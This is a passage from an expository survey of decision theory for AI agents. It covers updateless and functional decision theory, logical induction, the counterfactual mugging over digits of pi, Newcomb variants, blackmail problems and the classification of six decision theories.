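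Suppose the agent takes action 1. The axioms must then prove that action 1 pays 10. They also prove that the agent takes action 1, because they can verify each step of a successful proof search. So they prove that the utility is 10, and hence that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But Kurt Gödel showed that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. So if the agent takes action 1, Peano arithmetic is inconsistent and the utility is 0. The axioms prove this conditional, although they never prove that the agent avoids action 1. The post argues that we should trust the intuition that taking action 1 would not really have brought a utility of 0.

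### Supposing what the agent will not do

An agent that uses probabilities meets the same problem in another form. It calculates the expected utility of an output by conditioning on the supposition that it gives that output:

E[U | S(X) = Y] = E[U × 1(S(X) = Y)] / P(S(X) = Y)

The term 1(S(X) = Y) equals one if S returns Y on X and zero otherwise. If S is certain that it returns "heat" on "cold", then "wait" has probability zero and the formula divides zero by zero, so the last column of the greenhouse table has no total for S to compare with 78. Playing chicken doesn't carry over well to this setting. Benson-Tilsen considers an agent that immediately takes any action to which it assigns probability zero, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical statements, this may only raise the action's probability from zero to an infinitesimal amount.

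Kosoy's earlier metric instead stops the analysis before the agent knows too much. Every statement starts with a probability of one half, as if a coin toss had decided whether it was true. The agent then conditions on there being no contradictions up to a certain length, which Kosoy calls the *depth of analysis*. At greater depths, more statements reach a probability of one or zero. To evaluate an action, the agent uses the greatest depth at which it still gives a nonzero probability to taking that action.

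This gives the right answer when the agent can work out an action's payoff at a much shallower depth than it needs to work out which action it takes. That condition holds in a simple version of Newcomb's problem, but it may fail when a payoff depends on a long calculation. The agent could then prove that it won't take the action before it learns the action's payoff. When a commenter asked whether the method would let an agent trust its own reasoning, Kosoy agreed that it does not. An agent that reasons within a set of axioms can't make full use of them, because it can't prove from those axioms that everything provable from them is true.

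All these methods treat the agent's decision as the output of a known program, which Dai lists among UDT's unsolved problems in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023). An AI that has its source code and inputs as strings of symbols can turn the question of how its choice relates to someone else's into a well-defined mathematical problem. A person has neither her source code nor her inputs in that form, so it is unclear which mathematical problem she should solve to find out whether Omega's forecast depends on her decision.

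One reply to Dai suggested that people may have something like unconscious access to their source code, through an intuitive sense of which minds count as "you". It also suggested allowing for uncertainty about one's own code. Kosoy's metric partly does this by averaging over many programs T that might have produced the agent. But the formula gives a number only after someone specifies the machine, the utility function and the program q exactly, which nobody can do for a human being.

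A person could instead condition on a physical event, such as her brain going through what she calls deciding to pay. This approach is easier to apply but vaguer. Dai prefers to define a decision's consequences by what follows logically from "S outputs Y", because even a superintelligent AI could not know every detail of itself as a physical object. Dai also admits that the human case gives some reason to suspect that identifying agents with algorithms is the wrong approach.

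### A market in mathematical statements

A proof search with a limited budget either finds a proof or does not, but an agent often needs a degree of confidence in between. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introductory survey for mathematicians, makes this point about programs that cooperate if they can prove that their opponent will cooperate. It presents *logical induction* as one way for an agent to assign something like probabilities to statements it has neither proved nor disproved.

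*Logical Induction* (2016) introduced an algorithm that gives a probability to every statement in a formal language and refines those probabilities over time. The statements include claims about the outputs of long computations and about the algorithm's own probabilities. Dai's subroutine would have to evaluate both kinds of claims.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the method as a stock market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probabilities are its prices, so if it gives a statement a probability of 50 per cent on some day, anyone may buy or sell shares in that statement for 50 cents. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process keeps proving new theorems. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if, roughly, no trading strategy that runs in polynomial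 time can earn unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount of money.

Some digits of pi are at positions so remote that no trader can calculate them in time. Suppose that about half the digits in a list of these are even, with no pattern a trader could exploit. If the reasoner kept pricing shares in "this digit is even" at 70 cents, a trader could sell it one share for each digit, receiving 70 cents a share and paying out 50 cents on average, and the profits would grow without limit. A logical inductor can't allow this, so its prices for such digits must settle near 50 cents. If the digits had a simple pattern, a trader could profit from that too, so the reasoner would have to learn it, possibly long before the deductive process reaches the digits themselves.

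The same requirement gives logical inductors accurate beliefs about their own current beliefs, without the usual paradoxes of self-reference. This makes them much better candidates for Dai's subroutine than proof search alone. In the greenhouse, S could use market prices to estimate whether the engineers in P3 will conclude that it heats, even if their reasoning is too long for S to follow.

To compare its outputs, however, S needs conditional prices, such as the market's estimate of the utility if S returns "wait". The market corrects a wrong price by letting traders profit from it, but a conditional bet settles only if its condition comes true. Otherwise everyone gets their money back. If S always heats on "cold", nobody can profit by betting on what would happen if it waited, however wrong the price is. The criterion therefore does little to correct beliefs about outputs that S never gives.

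In a comment on Dai's 2023 post, a researcher working with Demski reported that they had built the obvious versions of UDT from logical inductors and had trouble defining such conditionals. Dai had listed how to define them as an open problem, along with whether any definition would lead an agent to make reasonable decisions.

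## Should the agent also ignore mathematical facts it has since proved?

An updateless agent never changes the weights of its world programs, but its estimates of how those programs run improve as it calculates. Once it has worked out a digit of pi, it no longer considers that a program using that digit might run as if the digit were different. In effect, it has updated on a proof instead of an observation. This does no harm in the greenhouse example, but it matters if Omega uses a mathematical fact in place of its coin flip.

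### A mugging with a logical coin

Omega tells the agent that it has calculated the millionth digit of pi. Before it knew the answer, Omega committed to asking the agent for $100 if the digit was even. If the digit was odd, Omega would give the agent $10,000, provided that the agent would have paid had the digit been even. Omega reports that the digit is even, and the agent confirms this by calculating it. A mathematical fact used this way is called a *logical coin*.

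With an ordinary coin, Dai's agent considers two world programs. With a digit of pi in place of the coin, there may be only one program, which calculates the digit and then runs either an odd or an even branch. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives each branch a probability of one half, so paying is worth $4,950 to it. An agent that has calculated the digit knows that the odd branch never runs, so paying is worth −$100. Under UDT, an agent considers what would follow if its algorithm returned a different output, but not what would follow if pi had different digits, so an agent that has calculated the digit refuses to pay.

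The question began with a bargaining problem. In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, Dai imagines an agent that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips. Omega has found that the millionth digit of pi is odd, and has therefore put this agent in charge of a universe that can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If the digit had been even, Omega would have put a staple maximiser in charge of a universe that could produce either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples. The staple maximiser now asks for control, arguing that before they knew the digit, each would have agreed to hand control to the other, since each would then have a one-half chance of getting 10^20 of the items it wants instead of 10^10. Dai wondered how far to take this principle, since an agent could also ask what deal it would have made if it hadn't known the *first* digit of pi.

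### A successor with one decision to make

Slepnev simplified the problem to a mugging in 2012, in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, and gave an argument for paying:

1. An AI has to write a program, P, that will face Omega's offer. The AI receives P's winnings and bears its losses. It can't calculate the digit, but P will be able to.
2. All that matters about P is whether it pays when asked, so the AI has only that one choice to make.
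3. Making P pay amounts to accepting the bet "win $10,000 if the digit is odd, lose $100 if it is even".
4. At even odds this bet is worth $4,950, so an AI that is willing to bet on unknown digits accepts it.
5. P therefore pays, even when it has a proof that the digit is even.

An AI that wants to keep acting the way it would want its successor to act seems to need a *logical prior*, a fixed set of weights over mathematical possibilities. It would have to keep using those weights even after some of the possibilities turned out to be contradictory, which Slepnev called "a very tall order". The AI could have to accept bargains that benefit copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5, even after calculating that 2 + 2 = 4.

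The argument is about what an AI should build. One commenter in the thread accepted that a logical prior was very likely the right answer to that question, but thought Dai was asking the harder question of which decision theory to follow oneself. An agent that already has the proof, and never wrote or approved a successor, can question the argument just as an agent can if it first hears of Omega's game after the coin has landed.

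### Would P have paid if pi were different?

Step 2 assumes there is a fact about what P would do if the digit were even. A commenter called jacobt doubted this. If the digit is odd, P will discover that when it checks, so it can never correctly verify that the digit is even. If we suppose instead that P's calculation has gone wrong, P has to start doubting its own reasoning.

Another reader suggested splitting P's code into two parts. One part calculates whether the digit is odd or even, and the other decides whether to pay, given the result. Omega can read the second part and see what it does with the answer "even", whatever the first part returns.

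A further reply tried to extend this to programs that don't divide so neatly, by comparing the lengths of proofs. Suppose the digit is odd. Since a false supposition implies anything, "if the digit is even, P pays" and "if the digit is even, P refuses" are both provable. But if P's code plainly tells it to pay, the first statement has a short proof, while any proof of the second has to calculate the digit and is therefore long. The reply proposed that Omega should believe the statement with the shorter proof, and so hand over the $10,000.

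A critic replied that, in practice, this means P gets the money only if the proof that it pays is shorter than the proof that the digit is odd. If mathematicians found a quick way to prove the parity of any digit, P could lose its prize through no fault of its own. The reply was that a logical coin may work as a coin only if its outcome is harder to prove than simple facts about the agent. Nobody would have committed to paying if 1 = 1, because everybody would have known the answer in advance. This makes Slepnev's conclusion less alarming, since the agent needs to ignore only facts that were out of reach when someone fixed its decision rule. Still, a fact that was out of reach for the AI may seem as obvious to P as 2 + 2 = 4 does to us.

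Omega has a similar problem. When the digit is odd, it has to work out what P would do in a case that is mathematically impossible. Stating the problem precisely therefore seems to require much of the theory needed to solve it. Dai thought that the bargaining version escaped this objection, because Omega never has to consider the other value of the digit there. The two bargainers have to work out what the staple maximiser would have done if it had been in charge, but that is part of solving the problem rather than stating it.

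Step 4 depends on how Omega chose its question. Omega's motives can't affect how a fair coin lands, but Omega might have picked a digit that it already knew to be even. Mild suspicion doesn't justify refusing, because the bet is worth accepting unless the probability of "even" is above 10,000/10,100, or about 99 per cent. The reader who raised this point was willing to pay, even over a fact as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4, if Omega had tossed a coin to decide whether an odd or an even digit would cost the agent money. That version is easier than Slepnev's because the agent can pay for the sake of the world in which the ordinary coin landed the other way, without giving any weight to mathematically impossible worlds.

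Nesov's deeper objection drew on his view, described in the last section, that an agent learns where it is among the possible worlds from an ordinary observation, but learns what those worlds are like from a calculation. In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* he added that the agent might also learn from a calculation whether a particular world belongs among them. Learning the digit therefore changes the value of whole strategies, and the agent can't just look up its next move in a strategy it chose earlier. At the start, the agent could predict how each strategy would look after each possible result. Nesov didn't know how it should balance those points of view, but he leaned towards refusing to pay in this puzzle.

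Another reader doubted that the two kinds of ignorance were so different. Suppose a safe contains an ordinary fact about the world, and the safe's combination is the solution to a mathematical problem. Someone who can't solve the problem is ignorant of both, and her uncertainty about the contents feels just like her uncertainty about the solution.

Nesov's distinction gives an agent a principled reason to pay when Omega uses a coin and refuse when it uses a digit. But it doesn't refute the successor argument, whose only premise is that the AI will bet on a digit it can't yet calculate. If the AI writes a program that refuses to pay, it turns down a bet that it values at $4,950.

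### Paying not to calculate

*Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016) points out that a "dumb" agent, which doesn't know the digit, pays Omega, while a "smart" agent, which does, refuses, even if both follow UDT. The dumb agent therefore doesn't want to become smart. If it expects to calculate the digit before Omega asks for payment, both it and Omega can predict that it will refuse when the digit is even, so it will get nothing when the digit is odd. Its expected winnings fall from $4,950 to zero, and it would pay up to that much to have its calculator taken away.

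This is the same problem that an updateful Alice has with her card, and UDT was supposed to avoid it. It affects any agent that gets better at mathematics over time and always acts on its latest estimates. Logical inductors are designed to improve their estimates over time.

The post also reports an argument for paying that Garrabrant made in conversation. Omega may be predicting the agent by simulating it, and may be feeding the simulation a false value for the digit, so the agent can't fully trust its own arithmetic. If the agent is real, it would rather keep its $100, but if it is the simulation, it would rather pay so that the real agent gets $10,000. Garrabrant advised following the policy the agent would have endorsed in advance, without trying to assign probabilities to being real or simulated. The argument is less persuasive if Omega only reads the agent's code, and the post raises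 the question of how much depends on the details of Omega's computation.

### Weights for theories that contradict themselves

In 2013, Slepnev and the researcher Paul Christiano worked on logical priors at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Slepnev described the goal in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* as an agent that pays Omega in a mugging over a digit of pi but still calculates that digit if someone offers it a straight bet.

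The first attempt built up mathematical theories one axiom at a time, checking only for contradictions with short proofs. It got stuck when both an axiom and its negation led to a short contradiction. The version that worked gives weights to ready-made theories, some of which may be inconsistent. One might be Peano arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is even", and another Peano arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is odd". One of these must contradict itself, but nobody can show which without a long calculation.

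The agent compares programs it could run next, instead of answers. To estimate how well a program B would do, it picks a theory at random by weight, then a random valid proof in that theory, with short proofs more likely. The probability that B yields utility u is the chance that such a proof establishes "if the agent runs B, the utility is u", given that it proves a statement of this form for some utility. The agent then runs the program with the highest expected utility. Slepnev called this UDT 1.5.

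Suppose someone offers a $100 bet on the billionth digit at even money. Betting without calculating is worth $0 on average. But a program that calculates the digit and bets accordingly wins $100 under both theories, so the agent chooses it. In the mugging, a program that calculates the digit and refuses if it is even is worth $0, while a program that pays is worth $4,950. The agent can therefore know the digit without acting on it in the mugging, much as an updateless Alice looks at her card and still hides it.

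*Naturalistic Logical Updates* tried to improve on this prior by looking for one under which the agent would treat later proofs as ordinary information wherever nobody was predicting or simulating the agent. Assigning one half to every statement isn't good enough, because the agent can't make sensible choices unless the prior has some structure.

The condition it proposed concerns sets of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "the digit is odd" and "the digit is even". If there is a proof that exactly one statement in a set is true, and the agent conditions its prior on the existence of that proof, the probabilities of those statements should then add up to one. It should make no difference whether the agent found the proof itself or learned that another computer had found it.

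One prior with this property comes from drawing random sentences and keeping each one that doesn't contradict those already kept. The check covers only the sentences' logical form and what they imply about provability, so a computer can always complete it. A commenter found it suspicious that the agent conditions on a proof existing and not on the statement being true. The reply was that the earlier agent doesn't automatically trust everything its later self will prove, so it would endorse only conditioning on the proof's existence. The post did not show that the agent's beliefs would ever become fully consistent, or that failing to find a proof after a long search would make it more doubtful.

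A deeper difficulty is that an agent has to calculate to use any prior. Benson-Tilsen, in *Open problem*, asks for a "thin" prior, which should be rich enough to predict the consequences of policies and make use of later calculations, but should not gain mathematical facts as it is worked out more precisely. Logical inductors, which set probabilities as market prices, don't qualify. Early on, the market prices "the 10^100th binary digit of pi is 0" at about 50 cents. If it runs long enough, its traders calculate the digit and the price moves close to $1 or to zero. This learning happens inside the market, and there is then no way to ask what the market would have believed if the calculation had come out the other way. The instability comes from learning new mathematical facts, so Benson-Tilsen doesn't object to a prior that starts with some built in, although the agent will refuse any mugging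 that uses them.

Another problem is control, which *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* places among the cases in which a limited agent has to direct a more powerful one. If the agent ignores only observations, it can leave its later self a simple policy that it fully understands. But it can't list future proofs in advance, so if it has to allow for them, it must leave the decision to a program that will have proved more mathematics than it has.

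### Knowing more than the predictor

Mathematical knowledge can cost an agent money even in problems where Omega doesn't use the digits of pi. Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem with the same boxes and payoffs as before, but with a predictor weaker than the agent. The predictor can't simulate the agent in detail, but it understands the agent's decision theory and knows how much computing power the agent has. The agent can simulate the predictor completely. LessWrong writers call this problem "agent simulates predictor".

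Suppose that the agent runs the simulation before it chooses. It then knows what the opaque box holds, and its options are:

| Simulation result | Take only the opaque box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Opaque box is empty | $0 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is better in each row, so the agent takes both. The predictor can follow this reasoning without simulating anything, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't run the simulation could still treat the prediction as depending on its choice. It would then take one box and get $1,000,000, so the stronger agent ends up with $999,000 less because of its extra computing power.

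Slepnev's formal model of this problem suggests that the agent's lack of trust in the predictor is also to blame. The predictor can search only fairly short proofs, but it uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that Peano arithmetic proves only truths. The agent can search every proof in Peano arithmetic. It takes both boxes, and the opaque one is empty. If the two exchange axioms and search limits, the agent takes only the opaque box and finds it full. It can now prove that the predictor's reasoning is sound, and therefore that the box is full exactly when it takes only that box. In the original arrangement the agent had no such proof, so it was arguably right not to rely on the predictor.

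Most agents can't switch to stronger axioms than all their possible predictors use. But an agent can make its choice easier to predict by deciding how to respond to the simulation before it looks at the result. A predictor can follow that early, simple reasoning even if it can't follow everything the agent does later.

### Choosing early how to use what comes later

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski (writing as abramdemski, 2017) turned this idea into a procedure for logical inductors. Suppose the agent has time to run its market for n steps. It pauses after a much smaller number, f(n), and uses the prices at that point to choose a policy. This policy is a program that takes the market's final prices as input and returns an action. The market then runs on to step n, and the agent takes the action the policy returns for the final prices.

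In the mugging over a digit of pi, the early market gives "odd" and "even" about equal prices if the digit is too hard for it to compute. Those prices favor a policy of paying, so the agent pays even if the later market's prices show that the digit is even. In Newcomb's problem with a weak predictor, the method works if f(n) is small enough for the predictor to reproduce the early stage. The early market's prices then reflect that a policy of taking one box leads to a full box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95 per cent confident that the agent will take only that box, the agent can do slightly better by taking both boxes about one time in twenty, for an average of roughly $1,000,050. If the amount in the box is instead proportional to the predictor's confidence, the best policy is to always take one box.

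The method's weak point is the choice of f. One example is log n, with which a market that has time for a million steps would choose its policy after about twenty, when it may have very little information about what its policies would do. A slower-growing f lets the agent pay in counterfactual muggings that depend on easier mathematical facts, but the agent then takes longer to reach reasonable policies. Demski called the method a "dirty trick" because nothing in it shows where to stop.

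Timing can also cause problems when the agent's existence depends on its policy. In one example, someone builds an agent to plant flowers and runs it only after checking that it will predictably do so. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never having existed. An early policy of planting flowers secures its existence, provided that the early market doesn't yet include the information that the agent exists. If the market starts with the agent's sensory data, the policy comes too late to secure the agent's existence.

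The method fails on at least one problem regardless of how fast f grows. Logical inductors need to try random actions occasionally to learn what those actions do, and in the Troll Bridge problem, a troll punishes this. Staying put is worth 5 and crossing safely is worth 10, but if the agent crosses as a random experiment, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Suppose the early market has a proof that crossing leads to 0. The agent will then cross only as an experiment, so crossing does lead to 0. The agent can follow this argument, and by Löb's theorem, the result that made an agent take $5 instead of $10 in the last section, it can then prove that crossing leads to 0. A slow-growing f only delays the discovery. Demski had sketched the proof without checking every detail, and Christiano doubted it.

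### Can an agent have it both ways?

If one early stage is too crude, a natural remedy is to add an earlier one. Richard Ngo suggested running the market for f(f(n)) steps and letting it decide how to use the market at f(n), which would in turn decide how to use the market at n. Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on the problem, replied that each added stage gives more protection against learning something harmful, but also gives power to an even less informed stage. He thought no general method could find the right stopping point. The market has to update on enough facts to leave its chaotic early state without updating on any it should ignore. To choose exactly the right facts, an agent must either think about all of them first, which defeats the purpose, or happen to start with a good prior.

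Soto describes the general trade-off in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. Using new information lets an agent handle situations that its prior misjudged, while ignoring it lets the agent keep acting in concert with the versions of itself that would have learned something else. The agent can't get both benefits in full from any given fact. Learning everything and then deciding which facts to act on doesn't help, because that decision would itself depend on everything the agent had learned. The trade-off disappears only if the agent can foresee how a fact will be useful, which it usually can't. For example, if it knew that a digit of pi would matter only in a television quiz, it could commit to calculating the digit for the quiz and forgetting it afterwards.

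Soto's main worry is conflict between agents. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who swerves whenever she sees that the other won't avoids a crash, but the other driver can exploit her by refusing to swerve. She may therefore want to commit to driving straight before she learns anything about him, and even before she thinks carefully about what he is likely to do. If he reasons the same way, they crash, each having maximised expected utility under a prior that a little more thought would have improved.

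Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent should never be afraid of information, because it responds to each new fact in the way its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed that updatelessness is exactly what an agent needs if it only wants to maximise expected value by its prior. But he expected updateless agents to do worse on average in complex environments, because they would get stuck with bad priors and fail to coordinate with each other.

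Yudkowsky's point holds for an agent that can rank every policy by its prior without learning anything in the process. Alice can do that with four policies and two cards, which is why looking does her no harm. An agent with limited computing power must calculate to find out which policy is best by its prior, and the results of those calculations are among the facts it might have wanted to ignore. Soto's trade-off therefore applies mainly to such agents, which include any that could actually exist.

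Someone who accepts the trade-off still has to decide, for each kind of fact, whether the agent should ignore it or act on it. One commenter on Soto's post proposed ignoring observations but always acting on calculations, so that an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. This agent would refuse to pay in the mugging over a digit of pi, but the commenter accepted this loss because such offers should be rare. If one seemed likely, the agent could build a successor that pays. Soto doubted that the line between observations and calculations is sharp, and expected the same problem to come up in bargaining, where other agents might not agree to respect that line. Building a successor also helps only if the agent does it before learning the digit, when the agent may not have thought enough to judge which commitments are wise.

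## Does leaving out the update settle how consequences are counted?

An agent that ranks policies by its prior still has to work out what would happen under each one. The rules of the counterfactual mugging link Omega's $10,000 to the agent's policy, but there are several ways to understand that link. The policy might cause Omega's prediction, or only be evidence of it, or the two might match because Omega and the agent run the same calculation. An agent that counts only causes may refuse to pay even if it judges every policy by its prior.

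### Six theories from two choices

MacDermott and colleagues separate the two choices with *mechanised causal graphs*. In an ordinary causal graph, an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second. A mechanised graph adds a mechanism node for each variable, which determines how the variable responds to whatever affects it. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, which is the same as its policy if it makes only one decision. An arrow runs from this rule to the agent's action. If a predictor has studied the agent, a path also runs from the rule through the predictor's mechanism to the prediction.

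In Newcomb's problem, the agent's winnings depend on both the action and the prediction. An EDT agent conditions on its action, which is evidence about its rule and so about the prediction. A CDT agent *intervenes* on its action, meaning it imagines that something outside the model sets the action. This cuts the arrow from the rule to the action, so the action no longer carries information about the prediction. An agent can instead intervene on its rule, which changes both the action and the prediction.

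Write A for the action, O for the observation, Π for the rule and do( ) for an intervention. Each theory maximises one of these quantities:

| | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful | E[U ∣ A = a, O = o] | E[U ∣ do(A = a), O = o] | the causal formula, in a logical model |
| Updateless | E[U ∣ Π = π] | E[U ∣ do(Π = π)] | the causal formula, in a logical model |

The functional and causal theories differ in what an intervention changes. Suppose two machines run the same source code. A physical intervention on one machine's rule does not affect the other machine, while a logical intervention changes what the code does everywhere it runs.

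"EDT" and "CDT" normally mean the updateful versions, while "FDT" means the updateless functional theory. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret FDT as combining updatelessness with a different notion of causation.

An updateless theory chooses a rule instead of an action and also stops conditioning on O. Alice's card game showed that the first change is useless without the second. MacDermott and colleagues write that choosing a policy while still conditioning "will not have the desired effect".

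### Four problems

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. In the transparent version, she fills the second box if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind *on seeing that box full*. The condition is needed because, if she forecast only what the agent would actually do, an agent could make every forecast wrong by taking both boxes when the second was full and only one when it was empty.

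The fourth problem, after these two and the counterfactual mugging, is Soares and Fallenstein's *evidential blackmail*. An AI that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the AI perfectly from its source code, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then sends a message asking for $100 million in exactly two cases: if there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI would refuse. The message explains all this, and the AI must decide whether to pay.

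The table shows each theory's choice and how much higher that choice scores than the alternative under the theory's own formula. It assumes that the agent's rule is in place before anyone examines the agent.

| | Newcomb | Transparent, box full | Mugging, tails | Blackmail, message received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box, $979,000 | both, $1,000 | refuse, $100 | pay, $50m |
| CDT | both, $1,000 | both, $1,000 | refuse, $100 | refuse, $100m |
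| Updateful FDT | one box, $979,000 | both, $1,000 | refuse, $100 | refuse, $100m |
| Updateless EDT | one box, $979,000 | one box, $979,010 | pay, $4,950 | refuse, $99.6m |
| Updateless CDT | one box, $979,000 | one box, $979,010 | pay, $4,950 | refuse, $99.6m |
| FDT | one box, $979,000 | one box, $979,010 | pay, $4,950 | refuse, $99.6m |

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem and in the counterfactual mugging, the choice depends only on whether a theory updates. All three updateful theories choose one way and all three updateless theories choose the other. In the transparent Newcomb problem, a binding commitment would raise an updateful agent's expected winnings by $979,010, from $11,000 to $990,010.

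In the standard Newcomb's problem, the updateful theories recommend different choices because they count consequences differently. For EDT, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. For CDT, the action can't change the probability that the opaque box is full, so taking both is always worth $1,000 more. Updateless CDT takes one box because it intervenes on the agent's rule, which affects the predictor, instead of on the action. Ignoring an observation can't explain this choice, because the agent has observed nothing.

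Five of the six theories recommend taking one box, so that choice reveals little about how an agent counts consequences. Similarly, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) think EDT is flawed but deny, in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, that Newcomb's problem shows this, because FDT and Meacham's cohesive decision theory also recommend taking one box.

Blackmail is a better test of EDT. Once the message has arrived, paying proves that there is no scandal, so the AI expects to lose only the $100 million. Refusing proves that there is a scandal, which means a loss of $150 million. EDT therefore pays, although paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. CDT refuses for that reason.

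Updateless EDT also refuses to pay, and it does so without considering causes. An AI with a policy of paying gets the message whenever there is no scandal, so its expected loss is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million. With a policy of refusing, its expected loss is 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million. The AI's policy is evidence about the scandal only after the AI conditions on the message. An agent can therefore avoid EDT's mistake by giving up either the update or the evidential way of counting consequences.

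Updateful FDT's choice is less certain because it depends on the order of the steps. MacDermott and colleagues expect it to differ from EDT's here, and the table follows them. If the AI first uses the message to estimate the chance of a scandal, then keeps that estimate while it imagines deciding differently, paying just costs it $100 million. But in a logical model, its decision also affects whether the researcher sends the message. If it first supposes that it pays, and only then conditions on having received the message, it again concludes that there is no scandal, and pays. FDT avoids this problem because it never conditions on the message.

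In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) work through a version with termites, in which the damage would cost $1,000,000 and the blackmailer wants $1,000. They count a $1,000 loss for an agent that would pay, whether or not it has termites. But such an agent gets the letter only if it has no termites, so its expected cost is $1,000 times the chance of having none. An FDT agent still refuses to pay when the cost is corrected this way.

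### Before or after the scan

The three updateless theories agree in the table only because of the assumption about timing. A CDT agent's resolution to pay, unlike an EDT agent's, covers only predictions that Omega has yet to make. LessWrong's reference entry on UDT puts the cutoff at the moment Omega scans the agent to simulate it later.

Updateless CDT has the same weakness as CDT. Suppose the scan has already happened, and let q be the probability that the simulation pays. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × q × $10,000 − $50, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.5 × q × $10,000. Refusing is $50 better for every q. The agent refuses even though it has not updated on the coin, because it no longer sees any way for its policy to affect Omega's prediction. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem had finished her examination before the agent's rule was in place, updateless CDT would go back to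 taking both boxes.

Soares and Fallenstein show how someone could exploit this. In *counterfactual blackmail*, a researcher has written a computer virus that would cost both the researcher and a trading AI $150 million. The AI can disable it by paying $100 million, and the researcher will release it only if confident that the AI will pay. A CDT agent would pay once the virus is out, since $100 million is less than $150 million, so the researcher releases it. An updateless CDT agent has a policy of refusing, so the researcher does not release the virus.

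In *retro blackmail*, the researcher obtained the AI's original source code before the AI could modify itself. The researcher predicts the AI's choice from that code, and nothing the AI does now can causally affect that prediction. Updateless CDT therefore pays. If the AI is sure that the researcher's model of it would give in, it would even spend up to $49 million to avoid being modified to refuse. An agent that treats its own choice and the model's as outputs of one algorithm refuses, and the researcher, foreseeing this, never releases the virus.

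Updateless CDT has another problem besides timing. Suppose two agents with identical code play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If a CDT agent thinks its twin will cooperate with probability p, cooperating has an expected value of 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so the agent defects whatever p is. An updateless CDT agent also defects, because neither twin has observed anything and neither twin's rule physically affects the other's. Agents that follow any of the other four theories cooperate with their twins and get 2 each instead of 1.

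### Is FDT the same theory as UDT?

Soares and Fallenstein describe Dai's UDT as combining two ideas: choosing policies without updating and treating a decision as the output of an algorithm. FDT also combines them.

Yudkowsky began with how consequences are counted. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a summary of his earlier theory, advises an agent to choose as though it controlled the output of the computation it carries out. But the formula still conditions on the rest of the universe, so the theory is close to updateful FDT. Yudkowsky acknowledges in the post that Nesov and Dai may have solved one of the theory's open problems with their updateless theory.

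Yudkowsky and Soares dropped this conditioning in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). There, the agent chooses the action a that maximises

E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

where V is the utility, P the agent's probabilities, G a graph of what depends on what, and x its observation. The observation doesn't alter P. It only determines which node the agent sets. An agent that sees a full box sets the output of its decision function for the input "full", much as Dai's agent uses its input to find out which calls to its algorithm it controls. As written, the formula chooses single actions, like UDT 1.0, but the authors prefer a version that chooses policies, like UDT 1.1.

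The remaining difference is how the agent supposes that its algorithm returns something else. An FDT agent performs surgery on the graph G. LessWrong's entry quotes Soares as saying that Dai doesn't endorse this and hopes for a method based on conditioning, with probabilities that allow for uncertainty about logic. The entry therefore describes UDT as counting consequences the way EDT does. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that Dai meant UDT to be evidential, but prefer to class it with FDT.

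The classification matters in a case like the smoking lesion. If the lesion influences people's decision rules, a rule of not smoking is evidence of good health, and an updateless EDT agent that believes in this correlation won't smoke. An FDT agent smokes, because its cancer risk doesn't depend on what its algorithm returns. Dropping the update makes no difference, because the agent has observed nothing. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT anyway, because the two seem to differ only on problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined. Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion confused. If every EDT agent refrained from smoking, there would be no correlation among EDT agents between smoking and the lesion.

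One example used against EDT is a choice between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes the agent do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done, and the agent then needs a $1,000 check-up. An EDT agent that is almost sure it will take the $1 treats taking the $100 as a sign that a ray has hit it. It therefore expects to lose $900 overall if it takes the $100, so it takes the $1. Updateless EDT avoids this mistake because the ray changes the agent's action but not its rule. If the ray changed the rule, the same problem would return.

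### How would an agent find out what depends on its choice?

Each way of counting consequences needs different information. MacDermott and colleagues explain that an EDT agent could use records of what similar agents saw, did and received. A CDT agent would need an experiment that assigned actions at random, so that no predictor could foresee them. An updateless CDT agent would need one that assigned whole rules in the same way. Nobody can yet describe, even in principle, the experiment an FDT agent would need. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

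A predictor's track record is not enough to make an FDT agent take only one box. Levinstein and Soares imagine a predictor who looks only at eye colour, in a world where 99 per cent of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed FDT agent that knows this takes both boxes too, because its eye colour doesn't depend on its algorithm.

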